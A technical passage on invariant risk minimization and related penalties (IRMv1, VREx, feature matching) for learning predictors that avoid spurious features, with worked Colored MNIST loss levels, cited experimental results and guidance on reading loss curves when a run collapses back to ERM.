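Few real datasets have a hundred environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in their experiments, and they call their theorem pessimistic. Colored MNIST helps explain the gap between the theorem and the experiments, because it has more training environments (two) than spurious features (one). Success there does not show that two environments would be enough for photographs with many kinds of background, lighting and camera.

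In another experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues used only three environments for a regression problem with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the problem, usually by orders of magnitude. The environments differed only in a single number, which scaled the causal inputs and one of the noise terms, so they varied in far fewer ways than the ten non-causal inputs suggest. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, assume for their lower limit that each environment's spurious mean points in a new direction.

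Adding environments also cannot fix a constraint that is too weak, such as that of IRMv1 in the two-bit problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments with the same error rate for shape are enough in this problem under the full IRM constraint.

### Matching features in stages

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, describe a method that needs a number of training environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. It looks for features whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment. IRM imposes the weaker condition that the best classifier be the same. In the example with environments A and B, the weighted sum has the same best coefficient in both but a different variance in each, so it would fail the stricter test.

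The method works in stages:

1. Divide the training environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of directions along which the features have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment. Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat with the next group, using only the directions that remain, until the number left equals the number of invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on these features with the data from all environments.

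A spurious direction may match across one small group of environments by chance, but it is unlikely to match across the next group too. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each stage can remove at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Going from 1,024 dimensions to one takes ten halvings, and doubling the initial number adds only one more. Each stage uses a constant number of environments, apart from logarithmic factors.

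The proof assumes that the covariances of the spurious features contain a random component that differs between environments. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption does not also make the problem easy for ERM and IRM. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the means are linearly independent, a purely spurious feature can still pass the IRM test.

Their proof for IRM is geometric. In each environment, the spurious weight vectors that pass with a coefficient of fixed size form an ellipsoid through the origin. For A and B, the ellipsoids are circles that meet at the origin, which represents no feature, and at (0.2, 0.4), which points in the same direction as p. Chen and colleagues prove that a second meeting point almost always exists, even in high dimensions.

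For ERM, any linear classifier with sufficiently high accuracy in every training environment is provably wrong at least half the time once the spurious means reverse. The required accuracy can be only slightly above 50% if the invariant features are weak.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, using 3 to 15 environments with 1,000 examples each. For the same number of environments, it had the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared. It needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM, as did CORAL, which also matches feature distributions but trains the classifier at the same time.

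Chen and colleagues also tried the idea on Noised MNIST, which adds a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits. In the training environments, the noise correlates with the digit, and its covariance changes between environments. Matching features without using the labels to train the network would not have produced useful features here, so they instead added matching at several layers to CORAL. This improved on matching only the last layer if the layers became narrower. With three layers of 24 units each, the improvement was not significant.

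The stricter test can also remove a useful feature. If one country's photographs show more calves than another's, the distribution of shapes among cows differs between the countries, but a given shape still indicates a cow equally well in both. Feature matching may therefore discard shape, while nothing in IRM's objective favours discarding it. Feature matching also requires the number of invariant dimensions as an input, and Chen and colleagues describe their linear model's assumptions as "fairly special".

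### Environments that barely differ

The number of environments matters only if they differ in ways that help identify spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one dataset are not diverse environments, because both have the same distribution. Randomly splitting one hospital's data into ten parts would produce ten nominal environments but no information about which features are spurious.

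Yoshida and Slavakis used a small regression problem to measure the effect of similarity. Five invariant inputs cause the label, each with a weight of 1. Five spurious inputs equal the label plus noise. Each environment has its own value of a number e, which sets both the spread of the invariant inputs and the size of this noise.

The table shows the mean squared error of the learned weights. A perfect model scores 0 in every column, and a model that ignores the invariant inputs scores 1 on the weights for those inputs. The mm-IRMv1 columns use a modified penalty that Yoshida and Slavakis proposed.

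| Values of e in training | IRMv1, invariant weights | IRMv1, spurious weights | mm-IRMv1, invariant weights | mm-IRMv1, spurious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 2 | 0.487 | 0.205 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 1.418 | 0.686 | 1.006 | 0.564 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.679 | 0.414 | 0.427 | 0.305 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0.986 | 0.524 | 0.527 | 0.273 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.179 | 0.570 | 0.736 | 0.373 |

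IRMv1's errors on both sets of weights rose about threefold as two environments became more similar. Five environments with e between 0.1 and 0.5 gave larger errors than two with e at 0.2 and 2. Using four environments instead of three over the same range of e, 0.1 to 1, did not reduce the errors either.

These averages come from only three random seeds, and some results varied widely between seeds. In the first row, the standard deviation of IRMv1's error on the invariant weights was 0.840, larger than the average error. Comparisons between neighbouring rows are therefore uncertain, but the increase across the first three rows is large.

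For VREx, similar environments also raise the penalty weight needed to overcome the average loss, as the earlier calculations for Colored MNIST showed.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to compensate for limited diversity by extrapolating the differences between the training environments. The usual IRMv1 penalty averages the gradient over all examples and then squares it, whereas theirs squares each example's gradient before averaging. An environment's penalty is then linear in its mixture of examples, so they can estimate the penalty for a more extreme mixture without generating any data.

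The first version, mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and can give negative weights to the others. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the larger penalty counts twice and the smaller one is subtracted. Penalties of 0.10 and 0.12 would combine to 0.14, which is as far above 0.12 as 0.12 is above 0.10. The second version, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties to their sum.

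Neither version can extrapolate a difference between the training environments' penalties if the penalties are equal. If both are 0.10, the first version returns 0.10 and the variance in the second is zero. The results are consistent with this limit. mm-IRMv1 reduced the error on the invariant weights by 72% with e at 0.2 and 1, but by only 29% with e at 0.2 and 0.6.

The new penalty also differs from IRMv1 in a way that could cause problems. With noisy labels, even the correct predictor has nonzero gradients on individual examples, although they average to zero. For the shape-only predictor on Colored MNIST, with half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient is zero but the average squared gradient is 0.1875. Both are zero for a predictor that always outputs zero, so a very large λ should push the outputs towards zero. This need not reduce accuracy, which depends only on the sign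 of each output, but it would affect the model's confidence.

Yoshida and Slavakis also trained ResNet-18 networks on four image datasets. The table shows test accuracy. Colored FashionMNIST is a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothes.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
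| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

v-IRMv1's clearest improvement over IRMv1 was 3.4 percentage points, on Colored MNIST. Neither version reached ERM's accuracy on PACS. For the two coloured datasets, Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using validation data from the test environment, which would not be available in practice.

The better version depended on network size. On Colored MNIST, mm-IRMv1 did best with a three-layer network of about 300,000 parameters, scoring 67.0% to v-IRMv1's 65.9%. With ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters, v-IRMv1 did best. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to sudden changes in mm-IRMv1's gradient when the largest penalty shifts from one environment to another.

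### Larger shifts between training environments

Collecting environments that differ more is a more direct remedy. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large shifts between training environments help every method, including ERM. In Colored MNIST, they raised the share of wrong colours in the second training environment from 20% to 50%, and left the first at 10% and the test environment at 90%.

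| Method | Test accuracy, training colours wrong 10% and 20% of the time | Test accuracy, training colours wrong 10% and 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| VREx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Greyscale network | 64.5% | 64.5% |

VREx matched ERM with both pairs. IRM did worse than either method with the similar pair, but about eight points better with the dissimilar pair. Zheng and Teng also swapped the colours of the test images to see how much each model relied on them. After training on the similar pair, the swap changed IRM's accuracy by 72.4 percentage points. After training on the dissimilar pair, it changed IRM's accuracy by only 9.6 points and ERM's by 27.2.

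However, the new environment both increased the difference between the environments and made colour less reliable on average. Colour was wrong 15% of the time across the similar pair and 30% across the dissimilar pair. Shape is wrong 25% of the time, so it went from being less reliable than colour to being more reliable.

ERM is affected only by the average share of wrong colours across the training environments. Two identical environments with 30% wrong colours would give it the same mixture of training data, so the shift between environments cannot explain ERM's improvement. IRM reduces to ERM when the environments are identical, so its eight-point lead over ERM on the dissimilar pair is a better estimate of what the shift contributed. This estimate is still uncertain because the standard deviation of IRM's accuracy was 4.8 points.

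Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. They compared three environments, where the noise in the spurious variable had variances of 1 to 3, with thirty, where the variances were 1 to 30. ERM came closer to the true model with thirty environments. By their formula, its weight on the spurious variable would be about 0.36 with three environments and 0.10 with thirty. But the spurious variable was also much noisier on average in the larger set, and that extra noise would reduce the weight even if it were the same in every environment.

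Their theoretical argument does not show that a larger shift improves learning either. Their main theorem assumes that the divergence between any two environments is at most α, and its error bound becomes smaller as α grows. But α is only an upper limit, so environments with no shift at all satisfy the same assumption.

### Choosing how to divide the data

These results suggest that it is better to divide data by a variable that changes the spurious correlations, such as the hospital, camera or period of collection. In their text experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues gave the inserted shortcut a different strength in each training environment. In real data the shortcut is usually unknown, so it is harder to choose a division across which its strength varies.

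Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing a dataset into environments by an arbitrary variable can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relationship. Suppose someone divided chest scans by whether the patient later received treatment. Treatment depends partly on the diagnosis, so the same scan could have a different probability of disease in each group. An invariance penalty might then discourage the model from using genuine signs of disease.

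The training data cannot fully show which features would change in other environments. Wang and colleagues state that associations observed in finitely many environments do not uniquely determine how sensitive features are to the environment. Determining that sensitivity requires further assumptions about the structure of the data or prior knowledge of its causes.

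## Can the penalty be near zero while the model behaves like ERM on new data?

Yes, it can, because both penalties depend only on how the model behaves in the training environments, and a flexible model can behave differently elsewhere. A model can get a small penalty without invariance by memorising the training data, but Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is another way, which works even with unlimited data. They construct a model that ignores the spurious features on almost every training example and uses them on almost every example from a sufficiently different environment.

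### Building the model

The data comes from the Gaussian model of their linear theorem, in which the d_e spurious features have mean y·μ_e. The input can now be any reversible function of the features, and the representation Φ can be non-linear. To keep the formulas short, let every spurious feature have variance 1. The construction has four steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e) around each training mean μ_e and another around its mirror image −μ_e, where ε is any number above 1. Each environment needs two balls because examples labelled 1 cluster around μ_e and examples labelled −1 around −μ_e.
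2. If an example's spurious features lie inside any ball, Φ outputs the invariant features and sets the spurious ones to zero.
3. If they lie outside every ball, Φ outputs all the features.
4. A single linear classifier, with the coefficients ERM would choose for the full set of features, turns this output into a prediction.

Inside the balls, ERM's spurious coefficients are multiplied by zero, so the model's predictions exactly match those of the optimal invariant predictor, while outside the balls they exactly match ERM's.

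### Why the penalty is so small

In high dimensions, almost all Gaussian examples lie at about the same distance from their mean, √d_e. With d_e = 1,000 this distance is about 31.6 and rarely varies by more than 2. If ε = 1.5, the balls have a radius of 38.7 and contain nearly everything. The share of training examples outside them is at most:

p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

Here the smaller of the two terms is 0.25, so p = exp(−31.25), or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A training set would need at least 37 trillion examples before we could expect one to fall outside.

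The IRM penalty is the squared gradient with respect to the classifier's coefficients. The invariant coefficients are already optimal, so their gradient is zero. An example inside a ball adds nothing to the gradient of the spurious coefficients, because its spurious outputs are zero. Only examples outside the balls contribute, so the gradient is roughly proportional to p and the penalty to p². If each training mean has a squared length of 1,000, the bound in the proof is about 10⁻²³, or 10⁻¹⁸ after multiplying by a λ of 100,000.

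The same model also has a near-zero VREx penalty. It matches the invariant predictor on all but a share p of the examples, so its error rates in different environments can differ by at most p. Their variance is then at most p²/4, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that when d_e is large, the training objective will often be lower for this model than for the optimal invariant predictor. On the rare examples outside the balls, this model makes ERM's predictions, which have a lower average loss. This reduces the overall loss by an amount roughly proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². On a real training set with no examples outside the balls, the two models have identical losses and penalties.

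All of this depends on having many spurious dimensions. The table uses ε = 1.5, and its last column follows from the Gaussian distribution.

| d_e | Bound p | Actual share outside an example's own ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻²² |

With one spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST, the bound is almost useless.

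### What happens in a distant environment

Let D be the distance between the test environment's spurious mean and the centre of a ball. The squared distance of a test example from that centre averages D² + d_e. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the ball's squared radius is 1,500. At D = 30 the average is 1,900, which is more than five standard deviations above the squared radius. If the test mean is at least this far from every centre, the model makes the same predictions as ERM on almost all the test data.

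The theorem requires a larger shift, with D at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e for every ball. The model then matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the test examples, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π). With three training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.00014, but D must be at least 134.

If the test mean is also a reversed combination of the training means, the model's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus q. This bound also requires that ERM's spurious coefficients predict reasonably well in each training environment and that the reversed signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant one.

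Testing on the reverse of one training environment's correlation does not expose the model's ERM behaviour, because the mirror-image balls cover that case. Suppose three training means are at right angles, each with squared length 1,000. A test mean of −μ₁ is at the centre of a ball, but −(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) is about 45 from the nearest centre, well outside every ball.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test mean −μ₁ | Test mean −(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) |
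|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant predictor | Ignores spurious features | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Constructed model | Ignores spurious features | Ignores them | Uses them |
| ERM | Uses spurious features | Uses them | Uses them |

The constructed model is not a case of ERM collapse in the strict sense, because it matches ERM only on distant data. Its training loss equals that of the optimal invariant predictor, which is higher than ERM's, so comparing it with the loss of a matched ERM run would suggest that the penalty had worked.

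### Limits of the theorem

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can have a near-zero penalty and score well on the training objective while behaving like ERM on new data. They do not show that gradient descent finds such a model, and their only training experiment uses the linear version of the problem. A network would have to learn to suppress the spurious features near the training data and use them further away, although nothing in the training data rewards this switch.

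The argument also applies to penalties other than IRM's and to fallback rules other than ERM. The model could follow almost any rule outside the balls, such as always predicting the same label, and its penalty would still be tiny. The proof shows that penalties measured on training data barely constrain a flexible model far from that data.

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training environments. In the proof, the overlap between training and test data matters most. These overlap heavily in Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour in the test environment also appears in training, so the theorem does not explain failures there.

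Kamath and colleagues also give conditions under which invariance carries over to new environments. They describe each environment by a parameter, such as the error rate of colour. If the data's probabilities are only known to change continuously with this parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Their positive results assume that the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, meaning that their values over a short range determine them everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, a representation that satisfies the full IRM constraint in almost any two training environments then satisfies it in all environments. For the weaker constraint behind IRMv1, their proof needs a whole range of training environments. These results require the constraint to hold exactly. The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues violates it by a tiny amount, and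 the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows exponentially with d_e.

### Evidence from trained networks

The theorem's linear ERM classifier can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data, but ordinary networks may extrapolate differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) examined eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. This tendency may not protect against a reversed correlation, though, because the reversal need not make individual inputs look unusual.

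Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) give a closer match to the theorem in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They built a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit gets a new random colour in each environment. Colour identifies the digit perfectly within an environment, but the colours in a new environment are unfamiliar. After training, they checked whether a linear classifier could tell from the network's last hidden layer which environment an image came from. For every method, including IRM and ERM, the classifier could not distinguish the training environments but could easily distinguish the unseen ones. The network's error rate on unseen environments was usually above 80%.

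The one exception was ERM+HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment. With a strong enough penalty, the unseen environments became indistinguishable too, and the error rate fell to 9%.

These networks were invariant only on their training data, which is the pattern the theorem describes. But ERM reached the same invariance without any penalty, and Galstyan and colleagues measured how similar the features were across environments, not the IRM penalty.

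Yoshida and Slavakis recorded the penalty in each of the last 50 epochs while training ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. IRMv1's penalty approached zero, while the penalties of their two modified methods stayed higher. But IRMv1 had the lowest test accuracy of the three, by at least two percentage points, so choosing the run with the lowest penalty would have picked the worst one. IRMv1 was still far better than ERM, which makes this a mild failure rather than a collapse.

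In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested whether training preserves an invariant solution. They started with a network that had learned digits without colour, then trained it on coloured digits with the largest penalty weight in their search. Under all six methods they report, including IRMv1 and VREx, test accuracy drifted away from its starting level as the network came to rely more on colour. In a similar test in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, the network trained with VREx stayed invariant, so the result for VREx seems to depend on the set-up.

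Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou suggest two explanations for the drift. The constraints may allow solutions that use colour, or the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints. Only in the first case would the penalty be small while the model relies on colour, and test accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

None of these experiments shows a trained network with all three properties of the theorem's model: a near-zero penalty, invariant predictions in training, and ERM's predictions elsewhere. The theorem is best read as showing that a small penalty does not rule out ERM-like behaviour on new data, not as predicting how training usually ends.

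### A single test environment can mislead too

If training data cannot settle the question, the obvious step is to test on a new environment. Most papers on Colored MNIST test on only one, in which 90% of the colours are wrong. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that testing on one environment can give a false sense of invariance. They trained on the usual two environments and tested on 19, with the share of wrong colours ranging from 5% to 95% in five-point steps.

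The ranking of methods changed with the test environment. At 90% wrong colours, IRM-Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, came first. Fishr, which equalises the variance of gradients across environments, came second and IRMv1 third. Below 40% wrong colours, the order reversed.

They therefore report two numbers for each method: its average accuracy over the 19 environments, and the gap between its best and worst accuracy. These are the results with the original training procedure, which uses all 50,000 images in every step:

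| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 points |
| VREx | 67.4% | 3.8 points |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.4% | 0.3 points |

The gap is needed because ERM and a model that always gives the same answer both have an average accuracy of about 50%. That model would score 50% everywhere, while ERM follows colour, so it scores about 95% at one end of the range and 5% at the other.

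On Colored MNIST, a fixed model's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on images with matching colours and on images with misleading ones, so it changes linearly with the share of misleading colours. Two well-separated test environments would therefore provide the same information as 19, apart from sampling noise.

The straight line also helps explain why IRM-Game ranks first. Given its lower average and larger gap, it can beat IRMv1 at 90% wrong colours only if its accuracy rises as colour becomes less reliable. Its model must therefore use colour in the opposite direction from the one that worked in training. This mistake raises accuracy in the usual test environment, but testing in a second environment with mostly correct colours reveals it.

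Training in batches of 1,024 images reduced IRM-Game's gap to 1.7 points and raised its average to 67.7%. The other invariance methods also improved, which Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute to smaller batches helping the optimiser escape poor solutions.

The same evaluation on CelebA, a set of face photographs, used smiling as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature. IRMv1 averaged 72.5% accuracy with a gap of 10.2 points, and ERM averaged 72.4% with a gap of 10.7. The penalty barely changed the average accuracy or the gap.

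### How to read a small penalty

A small penalty does not show that the model is the optimal invariant predictor, although a penalty that stays larger than sampling noise would produce rules this out. IRMv1's weaker constraint makes a small penalty even less conclusive. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes penalties that also cover non-linear classifiers as an open research problem.

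An invariant predictor must have equal training losses across environments only when the environments are equally difficult. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features whose relationships to the label are fixed, so a predictor based on either is truly invariant. The predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments and determines how often the second feature is zero and so uninformative.

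If θ is negative in all the training environments, the second predictor has the lower loss in each, and IRM selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, the second predictor's loss rises to 0.50, no better than always predicting zero. The VREx penalty would distinguish the two predictors, because only the second's loss varies between environments, but with a small penalty weight VREx could still select it. Neither predictor uses a spurious feature, so even genuine invariance does not guarantee the lowest loss in a new environment.

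The held-out environments therefore matter more than a very small penalty. Reversing a known correlation tests for the failure that Colored MNIST was designed to show, but detecting a model like the one in the theorem requires an environment whose spurious features are unlike both those of every training environment and their mirror images. For a model trained on scans from three hospitals, a fourth hospital with different equipment is a better test than a new sample of patients from one of the original three.

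## What do the loss curves look like when a run collapses?

When a run collapses, its training loss falls to the level of the matched ERM run and its loss on shifted data rises to ERM's level. Diagnosing collapse requires several curves and the loss levels that particular predictors would produce, because a low training loss can come from using colour or from memorising labels, and a constant predictor can beat ERM on reversed data.

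### What to record

Every few steps, log the following for both the invariance run and its matched ERM run:

1. the loss in each training environment;
2. the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the losses, both before multiplication by the penalty weight;
3. the penalty weight and the learning rate;
4. the loss and accuracy on unseen examples from each training environment (validation data);
5. the loss and accuracy on a held-out OOD environment.

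The total objective is a poor substitute for these curves because it also depends on the penalty weight λ. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings of the original IRM experiment on Colored MNIST, which ran for 501 steps and raised λ to about 91,257 at step 190. In the search that Kamath and colleagues describe, λ is 1 before the rise. For a model that makes the best use of both colour and shape, the training losses sum to 0.71 and the IRMv1 penalties to 0.0067. At step 190 its total objective would jump from 0.72 to about 608 without any change in the model. If the code also divides the objective by λ, the total would instead drop to 0.0067.

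Before the rise, λ is 1 and the penalty adds less than 1% to this model's objective, so the invariance and ERM runs should have almost the same curves up to step 190. If the curves clearly differ before then, the runs probably differ in something besides the penalty, such as the seed or the data order.

The usual Colored MNIST set-up has no validation data from the training environments, so some training images must be set aside. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had such data for a film-review sentiment task in which the spurious feature was the final punctuation mark, a full stop or an exclamation mark. The table shows accuracies on unseen sentences.

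| Model | First training environment | Second training environment | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| ERM without the punctuation cue | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

ERM's advantage on unseen sentences from the training environments must come from the punctuation, because memorised labels would not help there. The model without the cue did 7.1 points better in the second environment than in the first. Chance may explain much of this gap, because each set has only about 291 sentences (873 split three ways), so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points. Small validation sets can therefore make an invariant model look as though it depends on the environment.

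The held-out environment must differ enough from the training environments to reveal the shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting difference in error. Let γ be the correlation between the invariant feature and the label, and ρ the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the held-out environment. A model that uses only the shortcut then has an error rate (γ − ρ)/2 higher than one that uses only the invariant feature. On Colored MNIST, γ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.8 at test time, so the difference is 65 percentage points. If colour were right 80% of the time in the held-out environment, ρ would be 0.6 and the model that uses colour would have an error rate five points lower.

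Some papers use several held-out environments. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) draws ten colour probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and reports the worst accuracy. Two well-separated environments are enough for monitoring on Colored MNIST.

### Reference levels for Colored MNIST

The expected losses of ideal predictors follow from the recipe for the dataset. They are in nats, the unit of the usual cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time, so the best shape-only predictor assigns a probability of 0.75 to the label it indicates. Its loss is:

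−0.75·ln 0.75 − 0.25·ln 0.25 = 0.562.

This value is the same in every environment. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average in training, so a colour-only predictor trained with ERM would have a confidence of 85%. Its average training loss is −0.85·ln 0.85 − 0.15·ln 0.15 = 0.423. At test time colour is correct only 10% of the time, and the loss rises to −0.10·ln 0.85 − 0.90·ln 0.15 = 1.72.

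The ideal ERM solution combines colour and shape and has a training loss of 0.354. The table gives all the levels, with the IRMv1 penalty as an average per environment.

| Predictor | Loss, colour 90% right | Loss, colour 80% right | Average training loss | Test loss | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour only, 85% confident | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 1.72 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
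| Colour and shape | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.354 | 1.38 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

An average training loss below 0.562 means that the model uses colour, has memorised labels, or both. If the loss is below 0.354, the model must have memorised some labels, because colour and shape together cannot predict the labels that well. With 25,000 images per environment, the shape-only predictor's average training loss has a standard error of about 0.002, so differences from 0.562 smaller than about 0.005 may be due to chance.

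Validation data distinguishes between the two explanations. A validation loss below 0.562 shows that the model uses colour, since it has not memorised those labels. A higher loss does not rule out colour, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. For example, a network that predicts from colour with 99.3% confidence is right on 85% of the validation images, but its validation loss is 0.757, worse than a constant predictor's. In such cases, validation accuracy clearly above 75% shows that the model uses colour, because it could not reach that accuracy otherwise.

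Sampling error alone gives the shape-only predictor an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.00001 per environment. The colour-only predictor's penalty is about 800 times larger, so the two are easy to tell apart on a logarithmic scale. But a penalty near 0.00001 is consistent with success if the training loss is about 0.56, with a constant predictor if the loss is 0.69, and with memorisation if the loss is close to zero.

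Real networks do not quite reach these levels. In experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues, a greyscale network was right on 73.0% of the test data, not 75%, so its loss was probably somewhat above 0.562. For other datasets, measured levels can replace the calculated ones. The matched ERM run gives the ERM level, and a model trained without the spurious feature gives the level for the invariant predictor. The loss of a constant predictor can be calculated from the label frequencies. If nobody can remove the spurious feature from the data, the invariant predictor's level remains unknown.

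### Six patterns

Most papers show only accuracy, or only the result at the end of training, so parts of the following descriptions are derived from the reference levels.

In a **successful run**, training starts like ERM. The average training loss falls to about 0.42 as the network learns colour, and further as it learns shape, while the OOD loss rises well above 1. After the penalty weight rises, both training losses increase and converge near 0.56, and the OOD loss falls to about the same value. The end points in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* match this pattern, with higher β increasing the training losses and bringing them closer together. On real text, IRM also fit data like the training data less well than ERM did. Its validation accuracy on such data was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower in the nine comparisons by Grunenwald and colleagues.

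If a run **never leaves the ERM solution**, raising the penalty weight has no lasting effect. The two training losses stay about 0.14 to 0.17 apart until the network starts to memorise, and every curve stays close to the matched ERM run. The ERM accuracy curves published by Krueger and colleagues, described earlier, show the level to match, but the matching curves for IRM and VREx are derived rather than taken from their paper.

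In a run that **leaves and returns**, the OOD loss dips temporarily. The training losses first rise towards 0.56 and later fall below it again. If the network returns to colour without memorising, its training losses separate and the penalty rises. If it memorises, the training losses fall together and the penalty stays small.

The closest published curves are those of Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, described earlier, in which networks that already relied on shape drifted towards colour. The curves do not show the move away from colour that would come before this drift in a collapsing run, and they do not include the training loss or the penalty.

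Reporting only the best epoch hides this pattern. Xie and colleagues report each Colored MNIST run's best accuracy over 500 epochs, so a run that briefly succeeded and then returned to ERM would look the same as one that stayed invariant.

**Memorisation** drives the training losses below 0.35 and towards zero in every environment. The penalty should start near zero, because an untrained network barely responds to its input, then rise as the network learns colour and fall as it memorises. Krueger and colleagues saw both penalties fall during ERM training on Colored MNIST, and Lin and colleagues saw the same for the IRM penalty.

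The validation and OOD losses can keep rising after the accuracies have levelled off. For example, a network that has memorised its training images and predicts new ones from colour, with 99.3% confidence in every prediction, has a training loss of 0.007, a validation loss of 0.757 and an OOD loss of 4.51. Its OOD accuracy is still 10%, the same as that of the colour-only predictor with an OOD loss of 1.72.

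A constant predictor has a loss of 0.693 on every curve and a penalty of zero. A run can collapse to this predictor if the penalty weight rises too early. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou tried nine methods without ERM pretraining, and all nine failed at each of five penalty weights. The best test accuracies were 54.0% for IRMv1 and 53.1% for VREx, close to chance.

The last pattern, **reversed colour**, can score better on the test set than a successful run. In their random search, Krueger and colleagues counted a run as satisfactory only if it beat chance and its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy. They added the second condition because a higher test accuracy usually meant that the model had learned a rule such as "not color". Suppose a model predicts the opposite of what colour indicates with 60% confidence. Its test loss is 0.551, slightly below the shape-only predictor's 0.562,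 but its training loss is 0.855. An OOD loss clearly below 0.562 is therefore a warning sign.

This pattern is also a reason to log both penalties. The reversed model's losses are nearly equal in the two training environments, with a variance of only 0.0004, but its IRMv1 penalty averages 0.034 because its confidence is wrong in both environments.

| Pattern | Training losses after the penalty weight rises | Validation loss | OOD loss | Unweighted penalty | Evidence |
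|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rise and meet near 0.56 | About 0.56 | Falls to about 0.56 | Falls to about 0.00001 | End points observed, path derived |
| Never leaves ERM | Stay apart, close to the ERM run | Close to the ERM run | Close to the ERM run, about 1.4 or more | Close to the ERM run | ERM accuracies observed, the rest derived |
| Leaves and returns | Rise, then fall below 0.56 | Falls below 0.56, or rises with memorisation | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises unless the network memorises | Return observed in test accuracy, the rest derived |
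| Memorisation | Fall together towards zero | Rises away from the training loss | High and often still rising | Falls towards zero | Falling penalties observed under ERM, the rest derived |
| Constant predictor | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Zero | Near-chance accuracy observed, losses derived |
| Reversed colour | Above 0.56 | Above 0.56 | Can fall below 0.56 | IRMv1 penalty high, variance possibly low | Accuracies observed, losses derived |

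### A score for the remaining gap

A run can stop anywhere between the invariant predictor and ERM, and a simple score can express how far it has moved. Let A be the accuracy of the method on the held-out OOD environment. The *gap score* is:

(A of the invariant reference − A of the method) / (A of the invariant reference − A of ERM).

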